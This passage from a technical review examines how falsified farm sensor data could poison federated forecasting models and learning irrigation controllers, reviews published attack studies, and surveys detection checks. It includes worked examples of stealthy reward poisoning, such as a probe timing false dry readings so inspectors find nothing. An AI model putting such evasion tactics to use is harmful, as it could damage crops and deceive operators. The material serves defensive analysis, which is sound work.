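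The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, such as random noise or random changes to labels, from targeted poisoning, which aims to cause specific errors. The Indiana experiment tested only untargeted corruption. Its results are reassuring about broken equipment that produces noise, but they don't cover targeted attacks or accidental faults such as drift, which pushes readings in one direction.

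### Checks on the European figures

Constant errors should do more harm than random ones, but the −1.88 K effect from one region in nine is much larger than averaging can easily explain. The following checks are arithmetic on the published tables and do not come from the paper.

The nine regions are equally large and cover the same period, so each should have a ninth of the weight. If eight regions train towards the true temperature and one towards a value 2 K lower, the average should be about 0.22 K too low. At that point, the forecast is 0.22 K too low for each of the eight regions with correct data, which adds up to 1.78 K, and 1.78 K too high for the falsified region, so their opposing effects on training balance.

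At −1.88 K, the honest regions would pull the model up with a combined pull of 15, while the false region would pull it down with 0.12. The false region would need more than 90% of the weight to hold the model there.

| Biased regions | Bias predicted by simple averaging (K) | Reported bias (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | −0.22 | −1.88 |
| 3 of 9 | −0.67 | −2.08 |
| 5 of 9 | −1.11 | −2.09 |

The reported bias hardly depends on how many regions are compromised. All three values are close to the bias expected if every region had trained on biased targets.

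Chichifoi and colleagues explain that one persistent bias eventually dominates the model because the server keeps averaging it in. But the server also keeps averaging in updates from the honest regions, which correct the model more strongly as its predictions get colder. A Byzantine participant could keep sending equally large updates, whereas a client training on false data sends smaller ones as the model's predictions approach the false values.

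The training method doesn't obviously explain the result either. The team used AdamW, which takes steps of similar size whether the error is large or small. That should make the outcome more like a majority vote, in which eight regions would outvote one. Because a neural network is not linear, averaging its weights does not exactly average its forecasts, so some departure from −0.22 K would be normal. But it would be surprising if that effect brought the bias close to −2 K in every configuration.

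The squared errors fit the reported bias. A constant bias raises the mean squared error by its own square, so −1.88 K should raise it from 4.12 to about 7.7, and the paper gives 7.74. The model the team tested therefore probably predicted temperatures almost 2 K too low. But it may not have been the average of eight honest regions and one compromised one. For example, the software could have applied the bias to more regions than intended, or the team could have tested a compromised region's own model before the server averaged it. The tables cannot show whether either happened.

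At least one row of the results contains an error. For a single biased region that joins the attack late, it gives a mean bias of −1.745 K and a mean absolute error of 1.597 K, but on the same data the mean absolute error can't be smaller than the size of the mean bias. All four accuracy figures in this row are identical to those for a single region with a late patch attack, so somebody probably copied them from one row to the other. They fit the patch attack, which had a mean bias of only 0.208 K. The squared error for the bias attack should be about 7.2, not the published 4.46.

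The paper also gives conflicting descriptions of the training. According to one passage, the clients trained for five rounds with two passes over their data in each, but according to another, they trained for ten rounds with ten passes in each. The late attacks began in round 5, which makes sense only if there were ten rounds. The formula for the patch attack adds the hot spot to the inputs, but according to the description of the software, only the targets changed.

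Chichifoi and colleagues first released the paper on 15 December 2025 and revised it the next day. In the revised abstract, they still report that one compromised client shifts predictions by up to −1.7 K. They have published their code, so other researchers can rerun the experiment.

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites a study that supports the lower estimate, in which false labels had little effect because averaging diluted them. Until somebody confirms the −1.88 K estimate, −0.22 K is the safer guide to what one biased client in nine can do, though even that is a lasting error in one direction at all nine clients.

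### Measured results of the trimmed mean

The trimmed mean's success against the bias attack is plausible when one region is compromised, because uniformly low targets should make that region's weights unusual, and the rule then drops many of them. Its success is not plausible when five of the nine regions are compromised, because the honest clients are then in the minority.

The team ran the experiment in Flower with a trim ratio of 0.2 but doesn't specify which trimmed-mean code it used. Flower Labs' version applies the ratio to each end of the sorted values. With nine clients, 0.2 × 9 is 1.8, which is rounded down to 1, so the code drops the highest and lowest values and keeps seven. If the values from five biased regions all lie on the same side of the rest, four of them remain after trimming, and the average should still be about 1.1 K too low. The squared error would then be about 5.7,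 but the paper reports 4.35, slightly lower than the trimmed mean's error with no attack.

The failure against the patch attack is harder to explain. With one compromised region, the squared error rose from 4.39 to 15.81. If all the extra error was inside the false hot spot, forecasts there were off by roughly 11 K. Chichifoi and colleagues suggest that weather differs so much between regions that the weights from a patched region look normal, so the rule keeps them and discards weights from uncompromised regions.

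Keeping false weights can't fully explain the damage, because plain averaging keeps all of them and its error was only 4.27. Discarding honest weights did little harm on its own either, since the trimmed mean's error was 4.39 when nobody attacked. The damage must come from some combination of the two, and the experiment does not show which combination.

One possible cause is the known drawback of trimming each weight separately, that the combined model may not resemble any client's. Suppose three honest stations each have a model that forecasts soil tension by adding three weights:

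| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Forecast (cbar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 30 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Station B | 10 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Station C | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Plain mean | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

All three stations forecast 40 cbar, and so does their plain mean. The trimmed mean, which keeps only the middle value of each weight, forecasts 30, even though nothing has been falsified. In a real network, stations that start each round from the same weights will usually differ less than this, but the more their soils differ, the further apart their weights are likely to be.

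Peng and colleagues also found that the trimmed mean failed with neural networks in the image tests where each client held only one class and the plain mean did best. In a milder case, where each client held a mix of classes, the trimmed mean was again the worst rule when the attacker chose the label to which the model gave the lowest probability. These tests support the general finding that trimming can make results worse when honest clients differ, even if the European figures turn out to be wrong.

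For soil sensors, the nearest equivalent of a patch might be a probe that gives false readings only in certain conditions, such as after rain or when the soil passes 40 cbar. Its station would train on accurate data most of the time, and the false readings could look like the behaviour of a different soil. A trimmed mean would probably remove a constant offset more easily. Neither experiment tested this with soil data.

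### How much weight one station has

The damage from one false station depends on how many others train with it. Suppose one of the 144 Indiana stations always read 100 cbar too high, all stations used the same scale, and the station's model fully learned the error before each averaging step. After a round that included this station among 40 equally weighted ones, the shared forecast would be 2.5 cbar too high (100/40). The server would pick the station in 28% of rounds, so the average effect across all rounds would be about 0.7 cbar. In the five-probe block, the same error raised the mean by 20 cbar.

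Farm systems are often much smaller than the Indiana network. Dakhia and colleagues trained their irrigation model on seven microcontrollers, small chips with 256 kilobytes of working memory. The model reached 70–82% accuracy on these chips, compared with 80–85% on ordinary computers. This shows that a cheap field device can be a full client, with the training data and the sensor in the same unattended box.

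Each of the seven devices held data for a different type of soil. If one device's sensor gave false readings, data from the other six could not show the correct values for that soil. A rule that excluded the unusual device would leave the model with no data about its soil, whether its readings were false or accurate. The devices also trained on their own data for 50 passes before each of only three averaging steps, which gave each one many chances to fit its own readings, including any false ones.

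Grouping similar farms makes the genuine data more alike but leaves fewer farms in each group. In *Hierarchical Federated Learning for Crop Yield Prediction in Smart Agricultural Production*, Abouaomar, El hanjri and colleagues (2025) averaged models first among farms with the same crop and then across crops. In their simulation with synthetic data, the crop models predicted yields well for the three farms examined, while the model for all crops was often very inaccurate. A farmer would have good reason to use the crop model.

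Abouaomar and colleagues assigned ten farms to six crops at random, with at least one farm per crop. At least two crops therefore had only one farm, whose data alone determined the crop model. In a group of two equally large farms, a farm with false data has half the weight, and no aggregation rule can determine which of the two to trust. The design also passes the combined model to farms that switch crops, so errors could reach farms that never trained with the false one. Abouaomar and colleagues did not test any attacks. Transferring a poisoned model from one greenhouse to another poses a similar threat, which also remains untested.

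### After the false station leaves

Once the compromised station is excluded, further training on accurate data gradually removes its effect on the weights. If each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, about half of it is gone after seven rounds and 90% after 22, or about three weeks for stations that train once a day. Longer local training could make recovery much faster, because each station's model fits its own accurate data more closely before the server averages the weights.

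Neither experiment measured this recovery, though Chichifoi and colleagues compared attacks that began in round 1 with attacks that began in round 5. With one or three patched regions, the late attacks did slightly more damage. The team concluded that honest training had diluted the early attacks, but the compromised regions apparently kept their false targets until training ended, so an early attack had no extra time to fade. The differences were small, 4.74 against 4.76 for three regions and 4.27 against 4.46 for one, and the team didn't report how much the results vary between repeated runs.

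A direct test would be to train a model with one station sending false readings, remove that station, and count the training rounds until the forecasts recover. If recovery is slow, the server could restore weights saved before the attack. The operator would need to know when the false readings began, and the remaining stations would have to repeat all their training since then.

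## Experiments on controllers that learn from sensor readings

When a forecasting model is poisoned, the irrigation decision still depends on a threshold or a grower. A learning controller makes the decision itself and adjusts its rule based on the results. Under a fixed rule, a false reading usually affects decisions only while it lasts, but a controller that has learned from false readings can keep making wrong decisions after the grower replaces the probe.

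Researchers already study learned control for irrigation. *NDRL* (2025), for example, applies it to watering and fertilising cotton. The experiments below used simulated cattle, drones, games and traffic lights. None attacked an irrigation controller, so they are only indirect evidence about irrigation.

### How one reading becomes an observation and a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy to make the total reward as high as possible. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each situation. After every action, it updates the estimate:

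Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here s is the situation, a the action, r the reward and s′ the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the old estimate each new experience replaces. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to keep learning about the others.

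A controller can take a soil reading as an observation. *Mimir* (2026) describes an irrigation controller built on language models and calculates the water stored in the root zone by multiplying volumetric water content by a root depth of 600 mm. If a probe reads 0.05 too low, the result is 30 mm too low, and a controller that refills the root zone would apply 30 mm too much water.

The same reading can also determine the reward. An irrigation controller needs a penalty for letting the crop get too dry, but yield can be measured only once a season, so daily soil probe readings are a convenient substitute. One false dry reading then makes the field look dry and the controller's last decision look like a mistake.

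Reward poisoning means falsifying rewards so that an agent learns a different policy. Observation poisoning means falsifying what the agent observes during training. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats them as separate attacks, since an agent can receive a false reward even when its observations are accurate. If a soil probe supplies the data for both observations and rewards, an attacker who compromises it can falsify both.

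If the probe supplies only the observation and the reward comes from an independent measure of plant stress, repeated false dry readings can teach the controller to ignore dry readings. Each time the controller waters in response to a false reading, it incurs the cost of the water without reducing plant stress. When the grower later installs a working probe, the controller may leave a dry field unwatered.

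*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) examines a narrower form of observation poisoning in a mobile robot. The attacker adds a visual trigger to a small share of the training images but cannot change the reward or the robot's other sensors. The attacker wants a policy that works normally until the trigger appears. On a farm, the trigger might be an unusual sequence of readings from one probe, and ordinary tests of the controller would probably miss the backdoor.

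### Five fields with shared estimates

Suppose the five fields share two estimates, one for skipping irrigation and one for watering. Each day, the controller takes the same action in all five and learns from their average reward. Watering lowers a field's reward by 1, and a reported reading above 50 cbar after either action lowers it by 10. All five fields are moist, so skipping is right, but the fifth probe falsely reports dry soil after every skip.

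| Reward | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Field 4 | Field 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping, accurate readings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skipping, fifth probe false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| Watering | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Skipping now appears to cost 2 and watering 1, so the controller learns to water all five fields. The policy flips whenever 10 times the share of false probes exceeds 1, meaning more than one probe in ten is false. A single false probe is therefore enough to flip it in any group of up to nine fields.

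The false reading doesn't have to be extreme. When the controller averaged the readings themselves, the fifth probe had to report more than 118 cbar to open the valve. Here, a report of 51 cbar results in the same 10-point penalty as one of 200 cbar, so a range check doesn't help. The attacker can also time the false reports without access to the controller, because the probe shows whether the soil has just become wetter.

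The change is also quick. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight on future rewards, the estimate for skipping starts at 0 and falls below −1 after seven skips.

Keeping separate estimates for each field would limit the damage to field 5. The estimate for skipping would stay at 0 in fields 1 to 4 and fall towards −10 only in field 5, so the controller would overwater one field instead of five. But it would learn each field's estimates from a fifth of the data, and it would have no data for a newly added field.

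Another option is to keep the shared estimates and learn from the median reward. The median of the five rewards for skipping is 0, so the controller correctly skips, and it would take three false probes to change that. This has the same drawback as using the median of the readings. If field 5 really does get too dry after every skip, the controller never learns to water it.

### Limits on what false rewards can teach

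False rewards can move Q-learning's estimates only so far. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, review a proof that gives the limit:

largest change in the estimates ≤ largest change in the rewards / (1 − γ)

In the five-field example, γ is 0 and the average reward for skipping changes by 2, so the estimate can move by at most 2, and it moves by exactly that much. The limit is ten times the change in the rewards when γ is 0.9, and a hundred times when γ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weakest for controllers that must plan far ahead, such as over a whole season, because they need a high γ.

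The limit also suggests capping the penalty as a defence. If the penalty for a dry report were at most 5, one false probe in five could lower the average for skipping only to −1, the same as watering. However, one field that was really dry could not change the decision either.

An attacker can also change the policy in situations where every reward is accurate. Huang and colleagues describe a result in which falsifying the reward in one situation changed the policy in many others. This happens because each estimate includes the value of the next situation. If skipping at 30 cbar usually leads to 40 cbar, a false penalty at 40 cbar also makes skipping at 30 cbar look worse.

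#### When an attack is cheap

Some policies are hard or impossible for an attacker to teach by falsifying costs. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) identifies a range of false costs that can never produce the policy the attacker wants. *Reinforcement Learning for Linear Quadratic Control is Vulnerable Under Cost Manipulation* (2022) shows that, for a standard class of control problems, the attacker cannot teach certain policies however they falsify the costs. In an experiment, the attack gradually taught the agent another harmful policy, and the false costs were close to the true ones once the system had settled.

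*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for problems in which the rewards and the chances of each next situation are linear in a set of features. The test determines whether an attacker could make every action of the target policy look strictly best while leaving the rewards for those actions unchanged and keeping all rewards within bounds. If so, the attacker has to falsify a reward only when the agent departs from the target policy. The agent does this less often as it learns that policy, so the amount of falsification per round shrinks towards zero. If the attacker cannot meet these conditions, they must keep falsifying rewards at a steady rate throughout the attack.

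The watering example is one of the vulnerable cases. The attacker wants the controller to water every day, and the compromised probe falsely reports dry soil only after the controller skips a day. Once the controller has learned to water daily, it rarely skips, so the probe's readings are nearly always accurate. An inspector who checked the probe in the following weeks would probably find nothing wrong.

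The test is less certain for controllers that use neural networks. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated several control problems of this kind with linear features, and the test correctly predicted which would be easy to poison and which would be hard. They caution that the test's predictions are not guaranteed to hold for the original, non-linear problems. Their proofs also assume an attacker who knows the whole problem and sees every situation, action and reward.

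Much of the other work also assumes a well-informed attacker. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a study of a learned controller for a radio network, the attacker waits until the agent is doing well and then reverses the sign of its rewards or shrinks them. To do this, the attacker must know the agent's estimates, which a soil probe does not provide.

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes the effects of reward attacks as growing exponentially with the number of training episodes. That growth can't continue indefinitely in basic Q-learning, because the limit above applies however long the attack lasts. The proof of that limit doesn't cover neural networks, so the effects may grow exponentially there for a time.

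### A simulated cattle farm under attack

The closest agricultural experiment is by Chen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable Smart Farm Networks*. They simulated 20 cows with solar-powered ear sensors on a 40-acre farm for 24 hours. The sensors measured temperature, heart rate and movement. Five had full batteries and could send data over long distances to three gateways. The other 15 started with 10–20% charge and had to pass their data to a nearby sensor with more power.

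A learning agent at each gateway controlled what share of the low-energy sensors could send data. Every 60 seconds, it could raise that share, lower it or leave it unchanged. Its reward was the sum of two scores, one for accurate monitoring and one for saving energy. More transmissions raised the monitoring score but lowered the energy score.

The team assumed that attackers had compromised 30% of the sensors from the start. The compromised sensors could send false data, ignore the transmission rules, drain other sensors with fake requests or block connections. Separate attacks on the gateways altered the agents' neural networks or their inputs. In the main comparison, each attack on a sensor had a 10% chance of success, and the team varied that probability in further tests.

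As attacks on the sensors became more likely to succeed, monitoring quality fell and the remaining energy rose. Chen and colleagues explain that collecting data was less worthwhile when more of it was false, so the agents allowed fewer transmissions. A soil network that reacted the same way would save power but collect fewer of the accurate readings it needs to detect false ones.

The simulation calculated the monitoring score by comparing each reported value with the true one. False data could therefore lower the reward but not forge it, so this was not reward poisoning. The agents could learn that the data were bad because the reward reflected this comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the true values would not be available on a real farm and assume them only for training. A farm that trained a controller on its own probes would have no true values to protect the reward from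 false data.

The gateways also filtered the data. Each one classified measurements as low, normal or high, recorded how uncertain the classification was, and discarded data that differed too much from other sources. The comparison did not include a version without this filter, so the filter's effect is unknown. The team also did not report the effect of false data separately from that of the other attacks on sensors.

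Chen and colleagues' main proposal combines the learning agent with a fixed formula that scores each action. The formula's influence is strong at first and fades as the agent learns. This cut training time by 47.5% compared with starting from a previously trained model, and it made the agents less sensitive to attacks on the gateways, which is plausible because false data can't change a fixed formula's weights. However, the comparisons under varying attack levels averaged the first 50 training episodes, and the learning methods eventually performed similarly, so the advantage is mainly in early training.

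The movement and sensor data came partly from a real farm, but the team generated the false values artificially and did not test the controller on the farm.

### Drones that overstate their energy use

*Intent-driven Data Falsification Attack on Collaborative IoT-Edge Environments* (Yousefi, Bhattacharjee and Debroy, 2024) studied how false reports from some devices affect the others. Drones filmed a site and shared the work of analysing the images with a server. A controller first set aside the server capacity needed to meet each drone's deadline, then divided the rest in proportion to the share of battery each drone appeared to have used.

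Suppose four drones have each used 20% of their battery. Each gets a quarter of the spare capacity. If one falsely reports that it has used 40%, it gets 40% of the capacity and the other three get 20% each. Those three then have to do more of the analysis themselves, which drains their batteries faster.

The team tested this in simulations that included a real server and the small computers that drones carry. They compromised one or two of four drones, or three of eight. The false reports cut the compromised drones' energy use by up to 50%. With two of four compromised, the controller classified one of them as critically low on battery after 18 rounds instead of 26.

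Draining the uncompromised drones was harder. With one of four identical drones compromised, the attack did not drain the others faster. With two compromised, moderate exaggeration drained the others faster, but large exaggeration made their batteries last longer, because the controller then stopped sharing work with the compromised drones. For drones with different batteries, the paper lists an optimal exaggeration for this attack only when three of eight drones were compromised. Attacks meant to make drones miss their deadlines or run out of power succeeded in up to 61% of cases, depending on the setup.

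The controller in this study did not learn. It applied the same formula to new reports in every round, so the experiment shows how false data can distort an allocation but not how they corrupt a learned policy. Accurate reports would correct the next allocation, unless the controller kept a running total that included the false ones, but they would not restore the energy already used by the drones that had reported accurately.

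A farm with a limited water supply could have the same problem. If a controller divided the water in proportion to the readings in the five-probe example, the first four fields would get 78% of it when all the probes were accurate, but only 49% if the fifth probe reported 138 cbar instead of 38. The false reading would then leave those four fields too dry instead of too wet.

### False messages between trained agents

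Some systems have several learning agents, such as one for each irrigation zone, that exchange messages. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) altered messages sent to one agent in simulated navigation, pursuit and traffic tasks. The agents had finished training, so the attack changed their actions but not their policies.

The team found that making an agent act differently often does little harm, because another action may work just as well. Similarly, it may make little difference whether an irrigation controller waters at seven or eight in the morning. The team therefore calculated changes that would push the agent towards the actions it rated worst. They also used the agents' networks to choose which messages to change, which agent to target and when. In almost all the tests, choosing messages this way did at least as much damage as choosing them at random. Together,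 the new methods made the attack more effective in half of 30 scenarios.

This is a worst case for a farm, because the attacker knew everything about the agents and could rewrite messages in transit. Someone with one false probe can only change the reading its agent uses to compose messages. That may still be serious if one central agent decides for every zone, as in the semi-centralized irrigation scheduler described earlier.

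*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) summarises several defences against malicious messages. Some detect these messages and try to restore the originals, some train a classifier to recognise them, and others combine decisions based on different subsets of the messages so that no single message determines the result. Most need extra rounds of communication, which uses battery power in a field network. The paper's own method makes messages more resistant to corruption in transit, so, like encryption, it would not help against a probe that sends false readings.

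Researchers have also poisoned policies that several agents train together by federated learning. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites work on attacks that exploit both the learning process and the averaging of the agents' updates. A farm network that trained a shared irrigation policy this way would be vulnerable in both places.

### How long a poisoned policy lasts

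Replacing the probe in the five-field example does not immediately restore the right policy. After seven false reports, the estimate for skipping is −1.04, slightly worse than the −1 for watering. A single skip with accurate readings would raise it to −0.94 and make skipping the preferred action again, but the controller now skips only when it chooses an action at random. If it chooses at random on 5% of days, and half of those choices are skips, recovery takes 40 days on average, compared with seven for the attack.

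A longer attack, or one during a training period with many random choices, could push the estimate to −2. Recovery would then take seven accurate skips, or about 280 days, and would never happen if the controller made no random choices.

The opposite error corrects itself much faster. Suppose a field with its own estimates is too dry, but its probe has reported moist soil until the estimate for skipping reached 0. Once the grower replaces the probe, every skip receives the true penalty of −10. The estimate falls to −1 after the first skip and −1.9 after the second, so the controller starts watering. This error corrects faster because the agent repeats a bad action that false readings made look good, and so receives its true penalty, whereas it stops trying a good action that they made look bad.

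#### Measurements outside irrigation

The best measurements of recovery come from Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*. They corrupted learning programs by briefly disturbing the voltage or clock signal of the chip that ran them. In follow-up simulations, they inserted one wrong number into the weights of a trained agent and let it continue learning. The agent had to cross a small grid, in most versions without falling into holes, and each attempt was one episode. The team counted the episodes, up to 600, until the agent had an optimal policy again.

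| Features | Learning rate | Ordinary wrong values: recovered / changed the policy | Median episodes to recover | Infinite or invalid values: recovered / changed the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, one per grid cell | 0.7 | 23 / 23 | 3 | 2 / 30 |
| 8, shared between cells | 0.001 | 26 / 56 | 24.5 | 4 / 29 |
| 4, shared between cells | 0.01 | 35 / 48 | 8 | 4 / 25 |

With separate features for each cell, the agent always recovered from ordinary wrong values, though the slowest recovery took 469 episodes. When cells shared features, the agent often failed to recover in time. That would fit the concern about shared representations, but the three versions also used different maps and learning rates, so Slooff and colleagues don't attribute the difference to sharing. In a simple table of estimates, a learning rate of 0.7 removes 70% of an error in one update, while a rate of 0.001 takes almost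 700 updates to remove half.

Infinite and invalid values were much harder to remove, because a fraction of infinity is still infinity. The team also put one infinite value into a simulated traffic-light controller. Averaged over three runs, total waiting time rose from about 133 to 19,500 seconds and did not recover in 100 episodes, although only about 4% of the stored estimates were corrupted. A soil probe with altered firmware might be able to send an infinite or invalid value. The controller can easily reject such a value before learning from it, but the same check would not catch a plausible false reading.

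The team also tested a defence that keeps three copies of the estimates and corrects them by majority vote. In the traffic controller, it corrected all 72 faults that the attack caused in 200 attempts, while the other 128 attempts stopped the device. But the program reads each reward once and uses it for all three copies, so a false reward changes them all equally and the vote can't detect it.

These experiments required physical access to the controller's chip and corrupted a single number, whereas a false probe can send many false rewards over a season. An episode on the grid doesn't correspond to a fixed number of days on a farm, so the recovery counts can't be converted into irrigation time.

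Recovery from an attack also depends on whether the controller is still learning. Huang and colleagues distinguish the training phase from the execution phase, when a system uses a finished policy. If the operator stops training after an attack, accurate readings alone will not repair the policy.

No published study appears to measure how long a poisoned irrigation policy lasts after accurate data return. *Graph-Based Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Benders Decomposition* (2025) shows another way that old readings could continue to affect a controller. Its scheduler for a real centre-pivot field uses starting moisture and soil parameters estimated using data from May to August 2022. False readings from that period could therefore affect both the soil model and the first decision, and further training of the scheduler would not correct either.

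An irrigation controller also has few chances to learn. In a 150-day season with one decision a day, the controller in the five-field example would skip watering by chance about four times. If it needed seven accurate skips, it would still be overwatering when the season ended.

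## Tests of detecting and isolating a compromised sensor

An irrigation controller that has learned from false readings may not recover within a season, so the damage depends on how soon the false probe is detected. Checks range from simple limits on each reading to neural networks. Most of the tests below used broken sensors, network attacks or images, and none used a deliberately falsified soil probe.

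### Range and rate limits

The simplest checks compare each reading with fixed limits. In the Sydney park, Koçyiğit and colleagues treat a sensor as faulty if more than half of its recent values are missing, if it sends nothing for more than three days, or if its reading changes by less than 1% in 120 hours. They also reject values outside the sensor's range and sudden departures from the 24-hour median. A probe held at one false value would fail the 120-hour test, but an attacker could pass it by adding a little variation.

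Sensors that pass these rules go through two statistical checks, each of which flags a sensor if more than 30% of its values are unusual. The first identifies unusual values with an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate a value from the rest. The second counts a value as unusual if it differs from a 24-hour forecast by more than two standard deviations.

The isolation forest uses differences between readings taken a week or a season apart, and this may hide a constant offset. If the readings are a week apart, the offset shows up only in its first week, because after that both readings in each pair contain it. One week is 84% of the system's shortest data window (200 hours) but 19% of its longest (900 hours), so in the longest window the offset could stay below the 30% limit. Koçyiğit and colleagues don't report how many faults the checks caught or missed.

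A rate limit restricts how fast a reading may change. Rain can wet soil within minutes, but drying takes days, so the limit can be much stricter for rising tension than for falling tension. A jump from 38 to 138 cbar in 15 minutes is easy to reject. A false drop, which keeps the valve shut, is harder to reject because rain also lowers tension quickly.

A month of field data in *An Embedded Industrial Irrigation System with Weather-Integrated Intelligent Scheduling* suggests how such a limit could help. Soil moisture ranged from 32.2% to 54.0%, and the lowest value triggered irrigation. It was apparently the only one of 38,112 one-minute records below the 40% threshold. If so, moisture fell by at least 7.8 percentage points between consecutive records, which is far too much for soil to dry in one minute. The records cover only about 88% of the month, so the fall may have happened during a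 gap. Otherwise the low reading was probably a glitch, and a rate limit would have kept the valve shut until another reading confirmed the fall.

### Comparison with neighbours

A neighbour check predicts each probe's reading from the others. In the five-probe example, the first four fields average 33 cbar and the fifth normally reads 5 cbar higher, so its expected reading is 38 cbar. A report of 138 cbar is 100 cbar too high. Learning the usual difference between fields keeps the check from flagging a field just for being drier than the rest.

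The false reading can also make accurate probes look wrong. If the fifth probe reports 138 cbar, the average of fields 2 to 5 is 60 cbar, and the accurate 30 in field 1 looks 30 cbar too low. Using the median of the other probes, which is 35 cbar for field 1, avoids most of this problem.

The most thorough test of neighbour checks is in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024), which studied rain gauges blocked by dust or debris. A blocked gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct value, so a range check cannot detect the blockage. The study simulated blockages in real records from about 80 gauges in Oklahoma and about 23 in Kenya.

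The table shows each method's shortest average delay in detecting a blockage when 5% of gauges were blocked. It includes only settings where the method missed at most 5% of the blocked gauges and at most 20% of its alarms were false.

| Method | How it predicts rainfall at a gauge | Oklahoma (days) | Kenya (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mixture model | From up to five nearest gauges, after a year of training data | 10 | 20 |
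| Kernel regression | From a weighted average of neighbouring gauges | 16 | 70 |
| Joint Gaussian model | From the statistical relationship between all gauges | 16 | 75 |
| FZ-filter | From a simple comparison with nearby gauges | 50 | 130 |

Tematelewo suggests that Kenya was harder because its gauges were fewer and less evenly spread, and rain was less frequent. The distance to neighbouring gauges also mattered. When 15% of the Oklahoma gauges were blocked and the methods could use only neighbours at least 50 km away, the shortest delay rose from 27 to 78 days.

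Faults might show up sooner in soil probes than in rain gauges, because tension changes every day, while a blocked gauge looks wrong only when it rains. But an attacker can choose a value close to the neighbouring sensors' readings, unlike the constant zero from a blocked gauge.

A blocked gauge is harder to detect when most of the gauges around it are also blocked, because they all record a dry day. In Oklahoma, every method except the FZ-filter still met the limits on missed and false alarms when a small group of blocked gauges had working ones on every side. At the edge of the Kenyan network, none could meet the 20% limit on false alarms for groups of three or four. Tematelewo then developed methods that assess all the gauges together, and two of them detected groups of blocked gauges better than the existing methods. On a farm, an attacker might be able to create a similar group by compromising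 a single probe, if the system recalibrates accurate probes against it and they start to give false readings too.

The number of sensors that deviate can also help separate a fault from a real event. In simulations of water pipes, *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) found that leaks of 1.6 cubic metres an hour or more almost always affected several sensors, so a single sensor with unusual readings was probably faulty. This rule is less reliable in soil because one clogged sprinkler can dry out a single field, whereas pipes connect all the pressure sensors.

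#### Zones with only one probe

If a zone has only one probe, its readings can't be compared with others from the same soil. A reading of 138 cbar could reflect a dry field or be false. A second probe reading 38 cbar would reveal the disagreement but not which of the two is wrong. With three probes, a majority vote can reject the one that disagrees with the other two, provided that the soil is similar at all three.

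A probe in the next zone is a poor substitute. If each zone has its own valve, the probes' readings can differ just because one zone was watered more recently. Koçyiğit and colleagues also found that estimates based on other sensors are worse in sparse networks. For a zone with one probe, the best remaining evidence is how much water the zone received and how its crop is doing.

### Water balance and crop growth

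A water-balance model predicts how much water the soil should contain:

change in stored water = rain + irrigation − evapotranspiration − drainage

A probe's reading can be checked without a second probe by comparing it with the water content predicted from rain, irrigation and evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from the soil and passes through the plants. The difference between the reading and the prediction is the residual. Suppose the root zone is 600 mm deep and loses 5 mm of water a day to evapotranspiration. With no rain or irrigation, volumetric water content should fall by about 0.008 a day. If a probe reports an overnight fall from 0.25 to 0.20, the soil would have lost 30 mm, or six days' evapotranspiration.

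The prediction becomes less accurate over time. If the model underestimates evapotranspiration by 0.5 mm a day, its estimate of soil water will be 10 mm too high after 20 days. *A lightweight soil moisture prediction model based on irrigation cycle segmentation* notes that water-balance methods need many weather measurements and can accumulate errors. Restarting the calculation each day from the probe's latest reading removes the accumulated error, but it also includes any falsification so far in the new starting value.

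A cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector adds up residuals that exceed a small allowance and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. It can detect a persistent error that would look harmless on any one day, but an attacker who keeps each residual within the allowance will avoid the alarm. On a simulated robot task in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), a CUSUM-style detector flagged 40% of aggressively poisoned records but only 8% of those designed to look normal. In both cases, it also flagged 6% of clean records.

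Irrigation can test the probe, because soil water tension should fall after a field is watered. The test needs independent evidence that the water was delivered, such as a flow meter reading or the pump's power use. Ahmed, Reza and colleagues (2025), in *Abnormal Operation Detection of Automated Orchard Irrigation System Actuators*, used power consumption to look for malfunctions in irrigation equipment. If the pump ran normally and the reported tension did not change, either the probe is wrong or the water did not reach it. A probe with a constant offset would pass the test, because its reading still falls when the soil gets wet.

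The crop provides evidence that does not depend on the probe. Vakhnovskyi suggests using cameras for this purpose, to track plant height, leaf area and colour. *Development and field evaluation of a low-cost fuzzy logic irrigation controller* describes a three-year study in California in which Singh and colleagues compared 12 irrigation strategies on Bermuda grass. The amount of irrigation affected both the grass's greenness, measured weekly from the light it reflected, and the difference between leaf and air temperature.

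This supports using plants to check a probe, but neither work tested whether the method would detect one that reports false data. Growth also depends on disease, nutrients and heat, so a struggling crop doesn't prove that the probe is wrong. A crop in overwatered soil may also look healthy for some time. Plant checks are therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for first detecting a problem.

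### Autoencoders and false alarms

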